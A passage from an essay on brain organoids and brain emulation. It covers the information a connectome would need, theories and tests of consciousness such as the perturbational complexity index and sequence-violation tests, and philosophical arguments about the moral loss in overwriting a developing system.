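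To build a human connectome, the builders would have to specify which neuron each connection reaches and how strong the connection is. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 37 bits. Patel and colleagues say only that there are trillions of synapses, so the other inputs are assumed to be 1,000 connections per neuron and 5 bits for the strength of each, which brings the total to 42 bits per connection. For an organoid of 10,000 neurons, about the size used in Bristol, the table uses an assumed 100 connections per neuron and 19 bits per connection.

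| What the information describes | Arithmetic | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of all stimuli in one Tokyo network | 200 a day × 14 days × 1 | 3 × 10³ |
| Identities of all the Bristol letters | 1,300 × 4.7 | 6 × 10³ |
| All the Bristol stimulation patterns | 1,300 × 32 × 10 | 4 × 10⁵ |
| Connections in one small organoid | 10,000 × 100 × 19 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| A human genome | 3.1 billion × 2 | 6 × 10⁹ |
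| A human connectome with strengths | 86 billion × 1,000 × 42 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

The connectome needs roughly 600 billion times as much information as the Bristol letters, and still about 10 orders of magnitude more than the full stimulation patterns. Rewiring a single small organoid would take about 50 times as much information as those patterns contained.

The genome is enough to grow a brain, yet by the table's figures it holds only about two millionths of the information needed to list each of the brain's connections. It can be this short because it supplies rules for growth and leaves the details to chance and experience. Chemical guidance works through the same kind of rules, so at best it could produce a certain type of brain, but not a particular person's.

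The connectome figure is probably too low. Neurons may have ten times as many connections as the table assumes, and one number may not describe a connection well. Patel and colleagues cite a study in which it took an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to reproduce the input and output of a single human neuron. A state copy might need settings for each neuron as well as for each connection.

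The laboratory in the grown-brain example has no way to get each value to the right connection and make it stay there. This is a bigger obstacle than the quantity of data. If the laboratory spread the work over the nine months from month 3 to month 12, or about 23 million seconds, it would have to deliver roughly 150 million bits per second, which a fast home broadband connection can carry.

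## How to tell whether a developing system has experiences

We can ask most people whether they are conscious, but doctors judge whether an unresponsive patient is conscious mainly from what the patient does. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* mentions blinking or flinching in response to pain. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can We Measure Consciousness?* (2024), an interview with the philosopher Tim Bayne, covers other signs, such as following a command or sniffing differently when there is a smell under the nose.

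An organoid has no eyelids, nose or language, so none of these tests work on it. The assembloid that makes a muscle twitch is only weak evidence of experience, because a severed frog's leg also twitches when someone runs a current through its nerve.

An emulation would have the opposite problem, because a good copy of a person would insist that it was conscious, as the original would have, whether or not it felt anything. Ta Nea's *Υπάρχει συνείδηση χωρίς κύτταρα;* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbots, which learn from human writing how people talk about themselves. An unfinished emulation might not produce any intelligible words.

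In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues conclude that most of the tests proposed in recent years are of limited use, and that many populations have no test. Researchers therefore need a theory of what makes a brain conscious, so that they can look for it inside the system. In *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, Owen, Huang and Duclos (2023) compare organoids with brain-injured patients who give no sign of awareness. They argue that in both cases researchers with a validated theory could identify a capacity for consciousness from neural mechanisms alone. But the patients were once awake and talking, and nobody has had comparable evidence about an organoid.

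### What the main theories imply

According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when activity in a sensory area spreads over long-distance connections to a network across the brain. The information then becomes available for speech, memory and decisions. A cortical organoid has only local circuits, so on this theory it is not conscious. *‘Consciousnessoids’* suggests that researchers could build assembloids with the connections the theory requires, and these could be conscious on the same theory.

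Two of the theory's main developers, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), say they have given a "purely computational answer" to whether machines can be conscious. If that answer is right, an emulation that performed the right computations would be conscious whatever it was made of. They are more cautious about an existing AI system, partly because it lacks a body and a lasting memory of events. An emulation of an adult donor would at least have the donor's memories.

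Integrated information theory starts from physical causes instead. It identifies consciousness with how much a system's parts constrain one another's past and future states, beyond what the parts would do separately. An organoid's neurons excite and inhibit one another, so it probably has some integrated information and, on this theory, some experience, though perhaps very little. Defenders of the theory deny that a brain emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious, even if it talked like a person, because the computer's transistors affect one another in much the same way whether it is running the emulation or a spreadsheet. On this theory, a chip whose physical parts were connected like neurons might be conscious.

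The two theories therefore give nearly opposite answers about organoids and emulations, and experiments have not settled which is right. A large collaboration tested both theories on people looking at images. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony towards the back of the cortex while an image stayed in view, but the researchers did not find it. Workspace theory predicted a new burst of widespread activity when the image disappeared, but this was mostly missing. The Bernstein Network, a German network of computational neuroscientists, says the results challenge core assumptions of both theories.

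*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out further tests in monkeys and mice. *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026) argues that the field has reached an impasse because researchers wrongly assume that waking life is a stream of conscious representations.

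Other views hold that experience requires a living body. Ta Nea's essay adopts as a working hypothesis that experience comes from regulating a vulnerable body, because an organism has to stay alive and so what happens to it matters to it. On this view, a machine has nothing to lose, so an emulation has no experiences even if it begs its owner not to switch it off. It is less clear how the view applies to organoids. Their cells are alive and can die, but technicians do most of the work of keeping them alive, and the tissue has no body to regulate.

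NDTV's *Could Machines Become Conscious?* describes a thought experiment that Stephen Law, an Oxford philosopher, uses against the idea that only living cells can produce consciousness. Over a year, someone replaces each of your neurons with a tiny device that performs exactly the same function. You go on talking and behaving as before, and Law asks whether your consciousness would really have faded without your noticing.

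This counts against the bodily view but doesn't refute it. If the devices do exactly what the neurons did, you will say you feel fine whether or not your experience has faded, so we can't use your report to find out. A defender of the bodily view can also say that a neuron's job includes keeping itself alive, so a device without a metabolism doesn't do the whole job.

Some neuroscientists think feeling originates in the brainstem, which controls arousal and the cycle of sleep and waking. They point to children born with almost no cortex who still smile, cry and show preferences. On this view, a small brainstem organoid could matter more morally than a large cortical one, and an emulation of the cortex alone would omit the part that matters most. Undark reports that Annie Kathuria's laboratory already grows brainstem organoids, which are around a millimetre wide at about a month old. They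 resemble brainstem tissue but are far from being able to control arousal.

In the grown-brain example, integrated information theory could allow for some experience soon after month 3. Under workspace theory, experience would probably begin later, once long-range connections were carrying signals across the tissue. If feeling depends on the brainstem, the tissue could feel only if the laboratory grew one, and the example does not specify whether it did.

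### Measuring the complexity of a response

The perturbational complexity index is the best-known attempt to detect consciousness without relying on behaviour. It builds on integrated information theory's idea that the parts of a conscious brain affect one another widely without all doing the same thing. *Cerebral organoids* (Lavazza and Massimini, 2018) proposes using the index on organoids.

In people, the researchers first use a magnetic coil on the scalp to send a brief pulse into one patch of cortex. They record the response with EEG, repeat this many times and average the results so that unrelated activity cancels out. They then turn the averaged response into a grid, where each entry stands for one place at one moment. The entry is 1 if activity there was clearly higher than before the pulse, and 0 otherwise.

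Next, a program measures how far it can compress the grid. It reads the digits in order and cuts off a piece whenever it reaches a sequence that has not occurred before. Fifteen zeros in a row give only two pieces, because everything after the first zero is repetition. The alternating string 010101010101010 gives three. The irregular string 011010001011100 gives six: 0, 1, 10, 100, 0101 and 1100. A response that gives more pieces is harder to compress.

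The researchers then correct for the size of the grid and the proportion of ones:

PCI = (c × log₂ L) / (L × H)

Here c is the number of pieces and L is the number of digits. H measures how evenly the digits are split between ones and zeros, and reaches its maximum of 1 when the split is equal. An alternating string of 10,000 digits has only three pieces, so it scores 3 × 13.3 / 10,000, or about 0.004. A long random string scores close to 1.

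Finally, researchers compare the score with a threshold, usually 0.31 in people. They set this threshold using people who could say, at the time or after waking, whether they had been experiencing anything.

The index works well in people. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* describes long-lasting, widespread and varied responses in people who are awake, dreaming during sleep, or dreaming under the anaesthetic ketamine. Responses during deep sleep and under other anaesthetics are brief, local and stereotyped. Someone dreaming under ketamine may lie completely still, so the index can detect experience that a doctor at the bedside would miss.

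Researchers could easily do the same with an organoid by stimulating through one electrode and recording from the others, but they wouldn't know how to interpret the score. The human threshold comes from EEG, which is hard to compare with recordings from an organoid, and the score depends partly on how many sites the researchers record and how noisy the recordings are. Researchers also can't recalibrate the threshold for organoids, because an organoid can't report whether it had an experience.

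Cultured neurons also respond in complex ways when there is little other reason to think they are conscious. The Bristol organoids, for example, altered signals that passed through them. Flat cultures are a harder case for the index because they lack the cortex's original arrangement. When researchers adapted the index to such cultures, they added a drug that imitates acetylcholine, a chemical that helps keep the brain awake. The cultures' spontaneous activity became much more complex and their responses to stimulation moderately more complex, but few people would conclude that the drug had made the cultures conscious.

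The response score rose only modestly, which counts in the index's favour, since a cruder measure of spontaneous activity would have been more misleading. But complexity is only good evidence of consciousness if unconscious systems rarely show it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you start by giving an organoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conscious, and that 95 per cent of conscious systems get a high score. A high score then raises the chance to about 9 per cent if 1 per cent of unconscious systems also get one, but only to about 0.2 per cent if half of them do.

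Simpler measures are worse guides to whether a system has experiences. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, a 2026 review, treats synchrony, rhythms and information entropy as measures of "proto-conscious states". Entropy, which measures unpredictability, is highest in pure noise, and synchrony can be very high in an epileptic seizure, when people often lose consciousness. These measures describe some features of how a network fires, but calling them measures of proto-consciousness assumes, without showing it, that those features indicate proto-consciousness.

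The index would have a different weakness with an emulation. If the copy was accurate, its simulated neurons would respond to a simulated pulse as the donor's neurons did, so it would get the same score as the donor. Integrated information theorists and workspace theorists could agree on that score and still disagree about whether the emulation felt anything.

### Testing for a broken pattern

Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France proposed a different approach in *Neuron* on 11 November 2026. Melloni said she does not think organoids are conscious now, but she can imagine them being conscious in the future, given how fast the technology is developing (Weiler 2026, *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*).

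*Научат думать?*, a report by the Russian broadcaster 5-tv.ru, describes eight proposed tests of varying difficulty. Researchers would deliver repeated sequences of electrical pulses to an organoid, then change the sequence and check whether the tissue's activity changed in response. The harder tests matter most because some of the processing they require is associated with consciousness in people. Passing several tests would be a reason to investigate an organoid further, but would not show that it was conscious.

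The broadcaster explains the idea with syllables. Someone who keeps hearing "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu" comes to expect "bu" at the end, and is surprised if the last syllable is "ba", even though it is the same as the sounds before it.

*A theory of memory for binary sequences* describes the experimental method behind this example, which uses sequences of two different stimuli, A and B. In AAAAB, the B breaks a local pattern because it differs from the As before it, and the brain reacts automatically. But if AAAAB is the usual sequence, AAAAA breaks the global pattern, which is the regularity across whole sequences.

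With an organoid, A and B could be pulses at two different electrodes. The researchers would run one block of mostly AAAAB sequences with a few AAAAA, then a second block with the proportions reversed. The table shows which sequence should produce the larger response to the fifth pulse.

| Usual sequence | Rare sequence | If the tissue responds only to a change of electrode | If the tissue has adapted to the whole sequence |
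|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAB | AAAAA | AAAAB | AAAAA |
| AAAAA | AAAAB | AAAAB | AAAAB |

The first row is the informative one, because the two explanations predict different results there. But neurons respond less after repeated stimulation, and the second block contains more A pulses than the first. The neurons near electrode A would be more fatigued in the second block, so AAAAA could produce a larger response in the first block even if the tissue had not adapted to any sequence.

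Leaving out the fifth pulse avoids part of this problem, and the broadcaster reports that a response to a missing pulse is especially important in the proposal. If activity rises when the pulse was due, no stimulus at that moment can have caused it. The rise could still be an echo of the rhythm, since the activity of two joined organoids stayed at a raised frequency after earlier stimulation had stopped. The researchers could test for this by running another block in which four pulses were normal. An echo of the four pulses should appear in both blocks, but a response to the missing fifth pulse should appear only where five were usual.

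This is a better test than looking for complicated activity because it specifies in advance what the tissue has to do and allows controls for simpler explanations. But a few lines of code could detect a missing pulse, and nobody thinks such a program is conscious. The method's success in people may also depend on the rest of the brain, which an organoid lacks.

The pain-pathway assembloid responded when researchers gave it capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn. But according to 5-tv.ru, Melloni thinks cells can pass on such signals without consciousness.

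### Whether the tests measure awareness

In May 2026, Hakwan Lau and colleagues published an objection in *Neuron* that applies to much of this research. The Brighter Side of News' *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* describes their argument. Consciousness researchers often compare trials in which people see something with trials in which they don't. They may show each eye a different image so that awareness switches between the two images, mask an image by quickly showing another after it, or make an image so faint that people only sometimes notice it.

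But these methods usually also weaken the brain's processing of the image. A person who does not see a masked word is also worse at categorising it and responding to it. A difference in brain activity between the two kinds of trial might therefore reflect how well the brain processed the word rather than whether the person experienced it. Lau's team argues that findings which seem to support theories of consciousness may only show what a brain needs to function normally. The team does not claim that organoids or animals are unconscious.

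If they are right, the pulse tests are also weaker evidence of experience. An organoid that responded to a broken sequence would have processed information about it, but the link between this kind of processing and experience comes from human studies that may have confused the two. To separate them, researchers need cases where awareness changes but performance stays the same. Blindsight comes close, but the evidence for it depends on patients reporting what they can and cannot see.

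A defender of the tests can reply that they only need to pick out systems worth studying further. That seems fair, and it is roughly what Melloni and Dehaene are reported to propose. A test can be useful for this purpose even if it gives some false positives. But the reply is weaker if people take a failed test as reassurance that a system has no experiences, because a system might have simple experiences without being able to track sequences, just as a newborn can feel pain without recognizing the global pattern in a sequence.

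Kenneth Kosik, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, doubts that organoids are close to being conscious. He argues in the journal *Patterns* that they fit none of the working definitions of consciousness in current science. *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (2025), a post by Braingeneers, a research group he belongs to, says that today's technology falls far short but that future advances may need careful ethical consideration. Those advances could include organoids that learn, interact with the outside world or connect with other kinds of tissue. Laboratories have already produced simple versions of each, but have not combined them all in one mature system.

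Wood, Wang and colleagues reply in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* that it is premature to dismiss this possibility. They point out that organoids keep gaining functions that resemble those of the developing brain, and they question why consciousness should be the one function that sceptics exclude in advance. They want ethical assessment to continue alongside the science instead of waiting for a consensus.

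Kosik has the stronger argument about existing organoids. A fetus develops consciousness, if it does, while its cortex is connecting to a thalamus, a brainstem and a moving body, so we can't assume that an isolated piece of cortex would develop the same way. But his argument offers less assurance about future organoids, because the theories of consciousness that organoids fail to fit have problems of their own. Kosik seems to accept some of this, since he stresses in Live Science's *'We can't answer these questions'* how little anyone knows about consciousness.

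China's 2025 guidelines require "multi-modal consciousness cross-validation", according to Long and Han (2026), in *Brain organoids and brain disease organoids modeling*. Combining tests in this way helps if they fail for different reasons. But if they all respond to sophisticated information processing, they could all give the same wrong answer, and their agreement would make people more confident in it.

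Croxford and Bayne point out that knowing whether organoids are conscious would help researchers test theories of consciousness. But researchers would need a way of knowing this that did not rely on the theories they wanted to test.

### Islands of awareness and sentience candidates

Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini use the term "island of awareness" for a conscious system that receives no input from the outside world or a body and cannot express itself through behaviour. An organoid or a surgically disconnected part of a human brain might become one. In hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect most or all of one hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply.

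Dreaming makes it plausible that an isolated neural system could have experiences, because we have vivid experiences while largely cut off from our surroundings. But a dreamer's brain has received input for years, and most dreams plainly draw on waking life, whereas an organoid has no such past. The evidence from surgery that disconnects part of the cortex is also mixed. While the patient is awake, EEG recordings show slow waves in the disconnected cortex like those of deep sleep. This suggests that cortex without its usual connections may not support experience, even when it is large, mature and well supplied with blood, but slow waves are only an indirect sign that experience is absent.

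The philosopher Jonathan Birch asks when there is enough evidence to justify precautions. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify what might be bad for the system and design precautions. He calls a system an investigation priority if it falls short of this standard but more research is urgently needed.

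For organoids, he proposes a brainstem rule. An organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. Researchers could look for these cycles without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness. A tiny brainstem organoid without these functions would not qualify, but a larger assembloid might.

If integrated information theory is true, a cortical organoid might have experiences without a brainstem, and the brainstem rule would miss it. Birch's approach can handle this by adding other ways for a system to qualify as a sentience candidate, but each addition makes it harder to separate realistic possibilities from merely imaginable ones. I expect a working emulation of an entire human brain to qualify anyway, since a serious theory predicts that it would be conscious and we already know a great deal about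 what hurts the person it copies.

### Whether anything feels good or bad

A system can be conscious without being sentient in the sense that matters here, which is having experiences that feel good or bad. For example, a system whose only experience was a faint, unchanging grey would be conscious, but it would be sentient only if the grey felt pleasant or unpleasant.

Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, argue that when we don't know whether an organoid is conscious, and treating it as unconscious might harm it, we should assume as a precaution that it is conscious and ask what kinds of experience it could have. This question is useful because the appropriate precautions depend on the answer. Protecting tissue from pain, for example, is very different from giving it something to do. Answering the question still requires some theory of which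 neural mechanisms produce which experiences.

*Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* sets the moral limit at the start of consciousness, when an organoid might first be able to suffer. The brain has no pain receptors, but the membranes around it do, and these might also develop in an organoid. The paper adds that an organoid could suffer in other ways, such as from sensory deprivation.

That last suggestion may rely too much on how deprivation feels to us. People find isolation tanks and solitary confinement hard partly because they are used to seeing, hearing and having company, while an organoid has never had any of these. Deprivation could still be unpleasant for an organoid, but only if its tissue had some mechanism that made a lack of input feel bad.

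The available tests reveal almost nothing about whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant. A high complexity score does not distinguish a pleasant dream from a nightmare, and a response to a missing pulse does not show that the tissue was bothered by its absence. Similarly, DishBrain's longer rallies do not show that its cultures disliked random stimulation.

Researchers can look for trade-offs in animals. A hermit crab will tolerate a stronger electric shock before abandoning a good shell than a poor one, which suggests it is weighing the shock against something it values. An organoid has nothing comparable to give up, and if engineers built a choice into its software, they would also have decided what counted as a reward.

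## What a developing system would lose by being overwritten

Even if we knew that the tissue in the grown-brain example had experiences by month 12, we wouldn't know how bad it would be to overwrite it. Overwriting need not kill any cells, and afterwards a person wakes up with a character, a past and perhaps decades of life ahead. Any loss falls on whoever was there before. Its size depends on what gives a being moral status and on whether this being had a future of its own.

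Philosophers have mostly worked out their views on these questions while arguing about abortion and animals. The abortion debate also concerns a pregnant woman's claim over her own body, which has no counterpart here because nobody is carrying the tissue.

### Four grounds of moral status

If sentience is enough for moral status, the tissue has that status as soon as it can feel anything good or bad. *Human Brain Organoids* (Lavazza and Reichlin, 2023) defends this view against critics who care more about intelligence, partly because their standard could give moral status to a computer that has cognitive ability but no feelings. But sentience alone gives the tissue an interest only in how it feels. That leaves open whether tissue that felt nothing while being overwritten would lose anything.

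Other philosophers reserve the strongest protection for beings with higher capacities, especially self-awareness. Michael Tooley, in "Abortion and Infanticide" (1972), argues that a being has a right to life only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time and believes that it is such a self. He thinks a right to something depends on being able to want it, and a being with no idea of itself cannot want to go on existing. People who are asleep, severely depressed or indoctrinated keep the right, because they would want to live if they were not in that condition. The tissue has spent nine months without a body, company or language, so it seems unlikely to have acquired the concept. But a newborn baby hasn't acquired it either, and Tooley accepts that newborns have no right to life, which most people find very hard to believe.

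Membership of the human species is a more awkward test. The tissue's cells are human, but so are those of a donated kidney, and anyone who relies on species would have to say whether a brain with no body counts as a member. Tooley rejects the test altogether. He thinks species matters no more in itself than race does, and that we could not excuse killing intelligent Martians by pointing to their physiology. Lavazza and Reichlin give human origin a smaller role, suggesting that people who treat organoids purely as tools may come to respect human consciousness less. That might be a good reason for laboratories to be careful, but it would not show that anyone had wronged the tissue, because it concerns the effect on people.

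The remaining ground is potential, which is where the grown-brain tissue differs most from real organoids. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp (2025), in *When to create embryos or organoids for research*, observe that people who base moral status on species or potential may have to rule out embryo research and work on organoids instead, since organoids have far less potential than embryos to become a person. But the laboratory in the example grows the tissue in order for a person to wake up in it, so an argument that reassures people about today's organoids would not apply.

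### Protection in stages

Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu use several of these grounds at once in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*. They propose three levels of protection, depending on what an organoid could plausibly experience or do.

| What the organoid might be | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Not conscious, roughly equivalent to a fetal brain before 20 weeks | Follow the ordinary rules for human tissue and stem cells |
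| Possibly conscious, equivalent to 20 weeks or later | Use it only for important work that non-sentient material cannot do, use as few as possible, and avoid severe long-term suffering unless the aim is critically important |
| Possibly capable of advanced thought, for example because it interacts with its surroundings | Also screen for such abilities, and meet the needs that come with them unless the research makes this impossible |

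Twenty weeks of pregnancy is a deliberately cautious figure. Some estimates put the start of consciousness at about 25 weeks and the start of pain at about 30, but the evidence is too uncertain to exclude an earlier date. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think consciousness is unlikely before 24 weeks, though they note that doctors were once confident that newborns felt no pain.

We cannot tell from the tissue's age when it would reach this threshold, because published comparisons of organoid age with fetal age conflict. The tissue therefore might or might not already need special protection in month 3. By month 12 a cautious laboratory would have to treat it as possibly conscious.

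Koplin and Savulescu distinguish two ways moral status could come in degrees. On one view, equal suffering always counts equally, whether it occurs in the tissue or an adult, but beings with richer minds can usually suffer more. On the other, a being's higher capacities give extra weight to its interests, so the adult's pain would count for more even if the tissue felt exactly the same pain.

The proposal is a sensible guide to experiments on small organoids, but it fits overwriting badly. Most of its rules limit suffering, so a laboratory could comply with them by overwriting a system painlessly for an important enough purpose. Koplin and Savulescu do say that killing a self-aware being needs a weightier justification, because such a being can have plans for the future and so loses something even in a painless death. They also say that researchers should not give organoids more sophisticated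 abilities than the work requires, but this restricts nothing when the work aims to produce a whole person.

### Tooley's kitten

An embryo has no plans and no idea of itself, but it will normally grow into someone who has both. Some opponents of abortion conclude that the embryo already has a right to life. Tooley calls the underlying claim the potentiality principle. It holds that if a property gives adults a right to life, anything that will gain that property in the normal course of its development already has that right.

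Tooley argues against it by imagining a chemical that could be injected into a kitten's brain to make it grow into a cat that could think and talk as well as an adult human. Once the cat could do this, it would have as much right to life as we have. But he thinks it would not be seriously wrong to painlessly kill an ordinary newborn kitten instead of injecting it, because the chemical's availability would not give every kitten a right to life.

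Now suppose somebody injects a kitten by accident. The change has begun, but the kitten still has an ordinary kitten's mind. Tooley argues that if it was acceptable not to start the process, it is equally acceptable to stop it, even by killing the kitten. The injected kitten has the same kind of potential as a human fetus, so potential alone cannot make it seriously wrong to kill the fetus.

Tooley's argument depends on what he calls the moral symmetry principle. This holds that stopping a process before it produces its result is morally no different from declining to start it, provided that the motive is the same, stopping it takes hardly any effort, and nothing else of moral importance depends on the choice. In support, he describes a man named Jones who wants Smith dead. Jones sees that a bomb is about to kill Smith and says nothing, delighted that he won't have to do it himself. Tooley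 thinks staying silent is morally no better than shooting Smith.

We can agree about Jones and still doubt the principle, because Smith already has a right to life and so Jones wrongs someone whichever way he acts. With the kitten, the question is whether anyone yet exists who would lose the future that the injection has started to produce. Someone who thinks the injected kitten now has that future, and its uninjected littermate does not, can consistently say that only the injected kitten loses it by being killed.

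### Marquis and the loss of a future

Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, argues that killing you or me is wrong mainly because it takes away all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that our futures would have contained. A typical fetus also has such a future, so on this account killing it is usually wrong for the same reason, whether or not we call it a person.

Marquis's account handles some cases better than Tooley's does, including newborn babies and a suicidal teenager who sees no value in a future she would later be glad to have had. It also doesn't depend on species, so a Martian or a talking cat could lose as much as we could. But it would make the tissue's sentience less important than it first appears, because Marquis doesn't think a being has to feel anything yet to be a victim.

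Paul Bassen argued that an embryo can't be a victim because it has no mental life. Marquis replies that if an accident left him completely unconscious for a month, after which he would recover, killing him during that month would still wrong him. This is true, but the example is weaker than it looks because the unconscious man had a mental life before the accident and would return to it, while the tissue in month 3 may never have had one. We could say that killing him is wrong because it cuts off a life already under way.

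*The Value of Unrealized Possibilities* (Taylor, 2009) discusses a related objection from Peter McInerney. He argued that a fetus does not truly possess the future that Marquis assigns to it, because an adult's relation to his future is much stronger than a fetus's. Overwriting makes this objection stronger, because the life that the laboratory has planned will begin with someone else's memories.

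### Whose future is it?

In Tooley's thought experiment, a chemical causes a kitten to grow into a cat with the mental abilities of an adult human. Those abilities develop out of the kitten's brain, and the cat might remember being small. If the chemical instead filled the kitten's head with the memories and habits of a retired postman, we would hesitate to call the resulting life the kitten's future. Overwriting a developing system is much closer to this second case.

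The tissue's potential can therefore mean two things. It has the potential to carry the donor's organisation, much as a block of marble could become a statue of Napoleon, but the marble loses nothing if the sculptor never makes the statue. The tissue may also have the potential to develop its own mind into that of a person. For this it would presumably need a body, senses and people to look after it, and the laboratory has not planned to provide any of them.

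The tissue may have a future to lose even if its makers planned none, just as booking a calf in for slaughter does not make its death harmless. Its loss depends on what would happen, or could reasonably happen, if the laboratory called off the overwriting. But we cannot count every technically possible future. Otherwise, if an injection could enable kittens to talk, we would have to say that every kitten that didn't receive it loses a life of conversation. Perhaps the laboratory owes the tissue more than a passer-by owes a kitten because it created the tissue, just as parents owe their own children an upbringing that they don't owe other children.

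Marquis argues that contraception doesn't deprive anyone of a future, because before conception there is no identifiable individual to suffer the loss, only millions of possible pairings of sperm and egg. But the tissue is one identifiable thing. If the laboratory cancels the project and lets the tissue die, whether it has lost the planned life depends on whether it is the same individual as the person who would have woken up.

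Theories of personal identity differ on whether overwriting a system ends one individual and starts another. On the traditional psychological view it does, because people continue to exist only as long as their memories, character and other mental features carry on in the right way. Tooley likewise says that completely reprogramming an adult's brain with new memories, beliefs and personality destroys an individual and violates a right to life, even though no organism dies.

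The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that each of us is an embodied mind. DeGrazia (2003), in *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*, explains that on this account you survive as long as enough of your brain survives and can still produce consciousness, whatever happens to its contents. If the tissue could already produce consciousness and never lost that ability during the overwriting, the earlier occupant would survive and wake up believing it was the donor. DeGrazia prefers a biological view, on which each of us is a living human animal. A brain in a tank is not an animal, so on this view the tissue was never the same kind of thing as us, but what it was remains open.

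We may not have to decide between these theories to measure the loss. Even if the tissue's occupant survives, it keeps at most its own bare capacity for consciousness, which may not be enough to give it a stake in the donor's memories or plans.

### Discounting a future by how much of it is yours

McMahan develops this idea in *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests*. He starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a surgeon moves the two halves of a dying man's brain into the heads of his two brothers, and each half stays conscious throughout. The two resulting people are distinct, so they can't both be the original man. But what happens to him seems nearly as good as survival, because so much of his mental life continues in each of them. Both philosophers conclude that when we care about our own futures, we have reason to care about the relations that normally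 hold a life together rather than identity itself.

McMahan lists three such relations. Psychological connections are direct links, such as those between an experience and the later memory of it, or a desire and its later fulfilment. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. Continuity of consciousness requires only that the same capacity for experience persists, even if everything else has gone. McMahan also requires a connection to run through the same working brain matter, so a perfect replica of him in another brain would not give him a future to look forward to.

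These relations come in degrees, and they normally weaken over time. McMahan therefore says that the strength of your present interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be and on how strongly these relations connect you now to yourself when you receive it. He calls this a time-relative interest. The simplest way to combine the two factors is to multiply them for each future year and add up the results:

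Strength of interest = sum over future years of (value of the year × strength of connection)

The numbers in this example are invented. A good year has a value of 1, and the connection ranges from 0 for a stranger to 1 for yourself a moment from now. Suppose the laboratory would otherwise give the tissue a body and a good upbringing, and the tissue would live for another 80 years. The child is ten and has 70 good years left.

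| Being | Strength of connection to its future | Value without discounting | Value after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, month 3 | 0 throughout | 80 | 0 |
| Tissue, month 12 | 0.3 for 1 year, 0.05 for 9 years, 0.01 for 70 years | 80 | 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.7 = 1.45 |
| Child of ten | 0.9 for 10 years, 0.6 for 20 years, 0.3 for 40 years | 70 | 9 + 12 + 12 = 33 |

Without discounting, death would be worse for the tissue than for the child, because the tissue has more good years to lose. The worst time to die would then be right after coming into existence. McMahan finds this deeply implausible. Most people agree in practice, since they don't mourn an early miscarriage as they would the death of a twelve-year-old. With discounting, the child loses about 23 times as much as the month-12 tissue. The month-3 tissue loses nothing, because it has no mental life yet to connect with anything later.

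The comparison with the child doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If every connection in the month-12 tissue were ten times as strong, capped at 1, the tissue's loss would rise to 12.5, still well under half of the child's. The quality of the life the tissue would otherwise have had matters more. If the laboratory would have just kept it in a tank, where a year was worth a twentieth of a good year, the loss would fall to about 0.07. If those years would have been miserable, the tissue would be better off without them.

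It is also unclear what would count as a psychological connection in young tissue. Some organoid neurons fire in a preferred order, but that order would connect the tissue to its future in McMahan's sense only if it carried something mental, such as a memory or a desire. The figure of 0.3 assumes that some of the tissue's organisation carries something mental, which nobody has shown.

### Objections to discounting

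McMahan's account has trouble with newborns. *Time-Relative Interests and Abortion*, a 2007 article in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, argues that if the account permits abortion, it also permits other things, and infanticide is the obvious worry. A newborn's connection to its adult life is very weak, so the formula would give it a small interest in surviving. Anyone who is certain that killing a baby is gravely wrong needs a reason beyond the baby's time-relative interests, and that reason might also protect tissue with a similar mind.

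Injury raises a different problem. Suppose the laboratory damages the tissue in month 4, then abandons the overwriting and raises whoever develops there as a person with a life of their own. The tissue had almost no interest in its distant future in month 4, but it seems absurd to say the damage hardly mattered. McMahan's first answer was to count the person's later interests, many of which the damage would frustrate.

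McMahan now thinks that this often fails. He imagines a woman who neglects precautions during pregnancy, so that her child is born with spina bifida, a condition in which the spine does not form properly. The same child would otherwise have been born without it. Because of the condition, the child grows up to have a different career, partner, children and values. As an adult, she may reasonably prefer the life and people she loves to an alternative that would feel like a stranger's. The injury made her life less good overall, but it may not have gone against the interests she actually came to have. McMahan still thinks the mother acted wrongly. He concludes that we must often explain this wrong in the same way as the wrong of creating a worse-off person instead of a different, better-off one. Creating the worse-off person is therefore more serious than most people suppose.

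Tim Campbell has objected that the account can make our choices go round in a circle. His example has two individuals, Alex and Ben, and three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Alex | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | Dies as a newborn | Lives to 80 |
| Y | Lives to 30 | Lives to 80 |
| Z | Lives to 70 | Dies as a newborn |

Y seems better than X, because Alex gets 30 years and Ben loses nothing. Z seems better than Y if we think saving a man of 30 is more important than saving a newborn. But X seems better than Z, since one of two newborns will die and Ben would have the longer life. These three judgments form a cycle.

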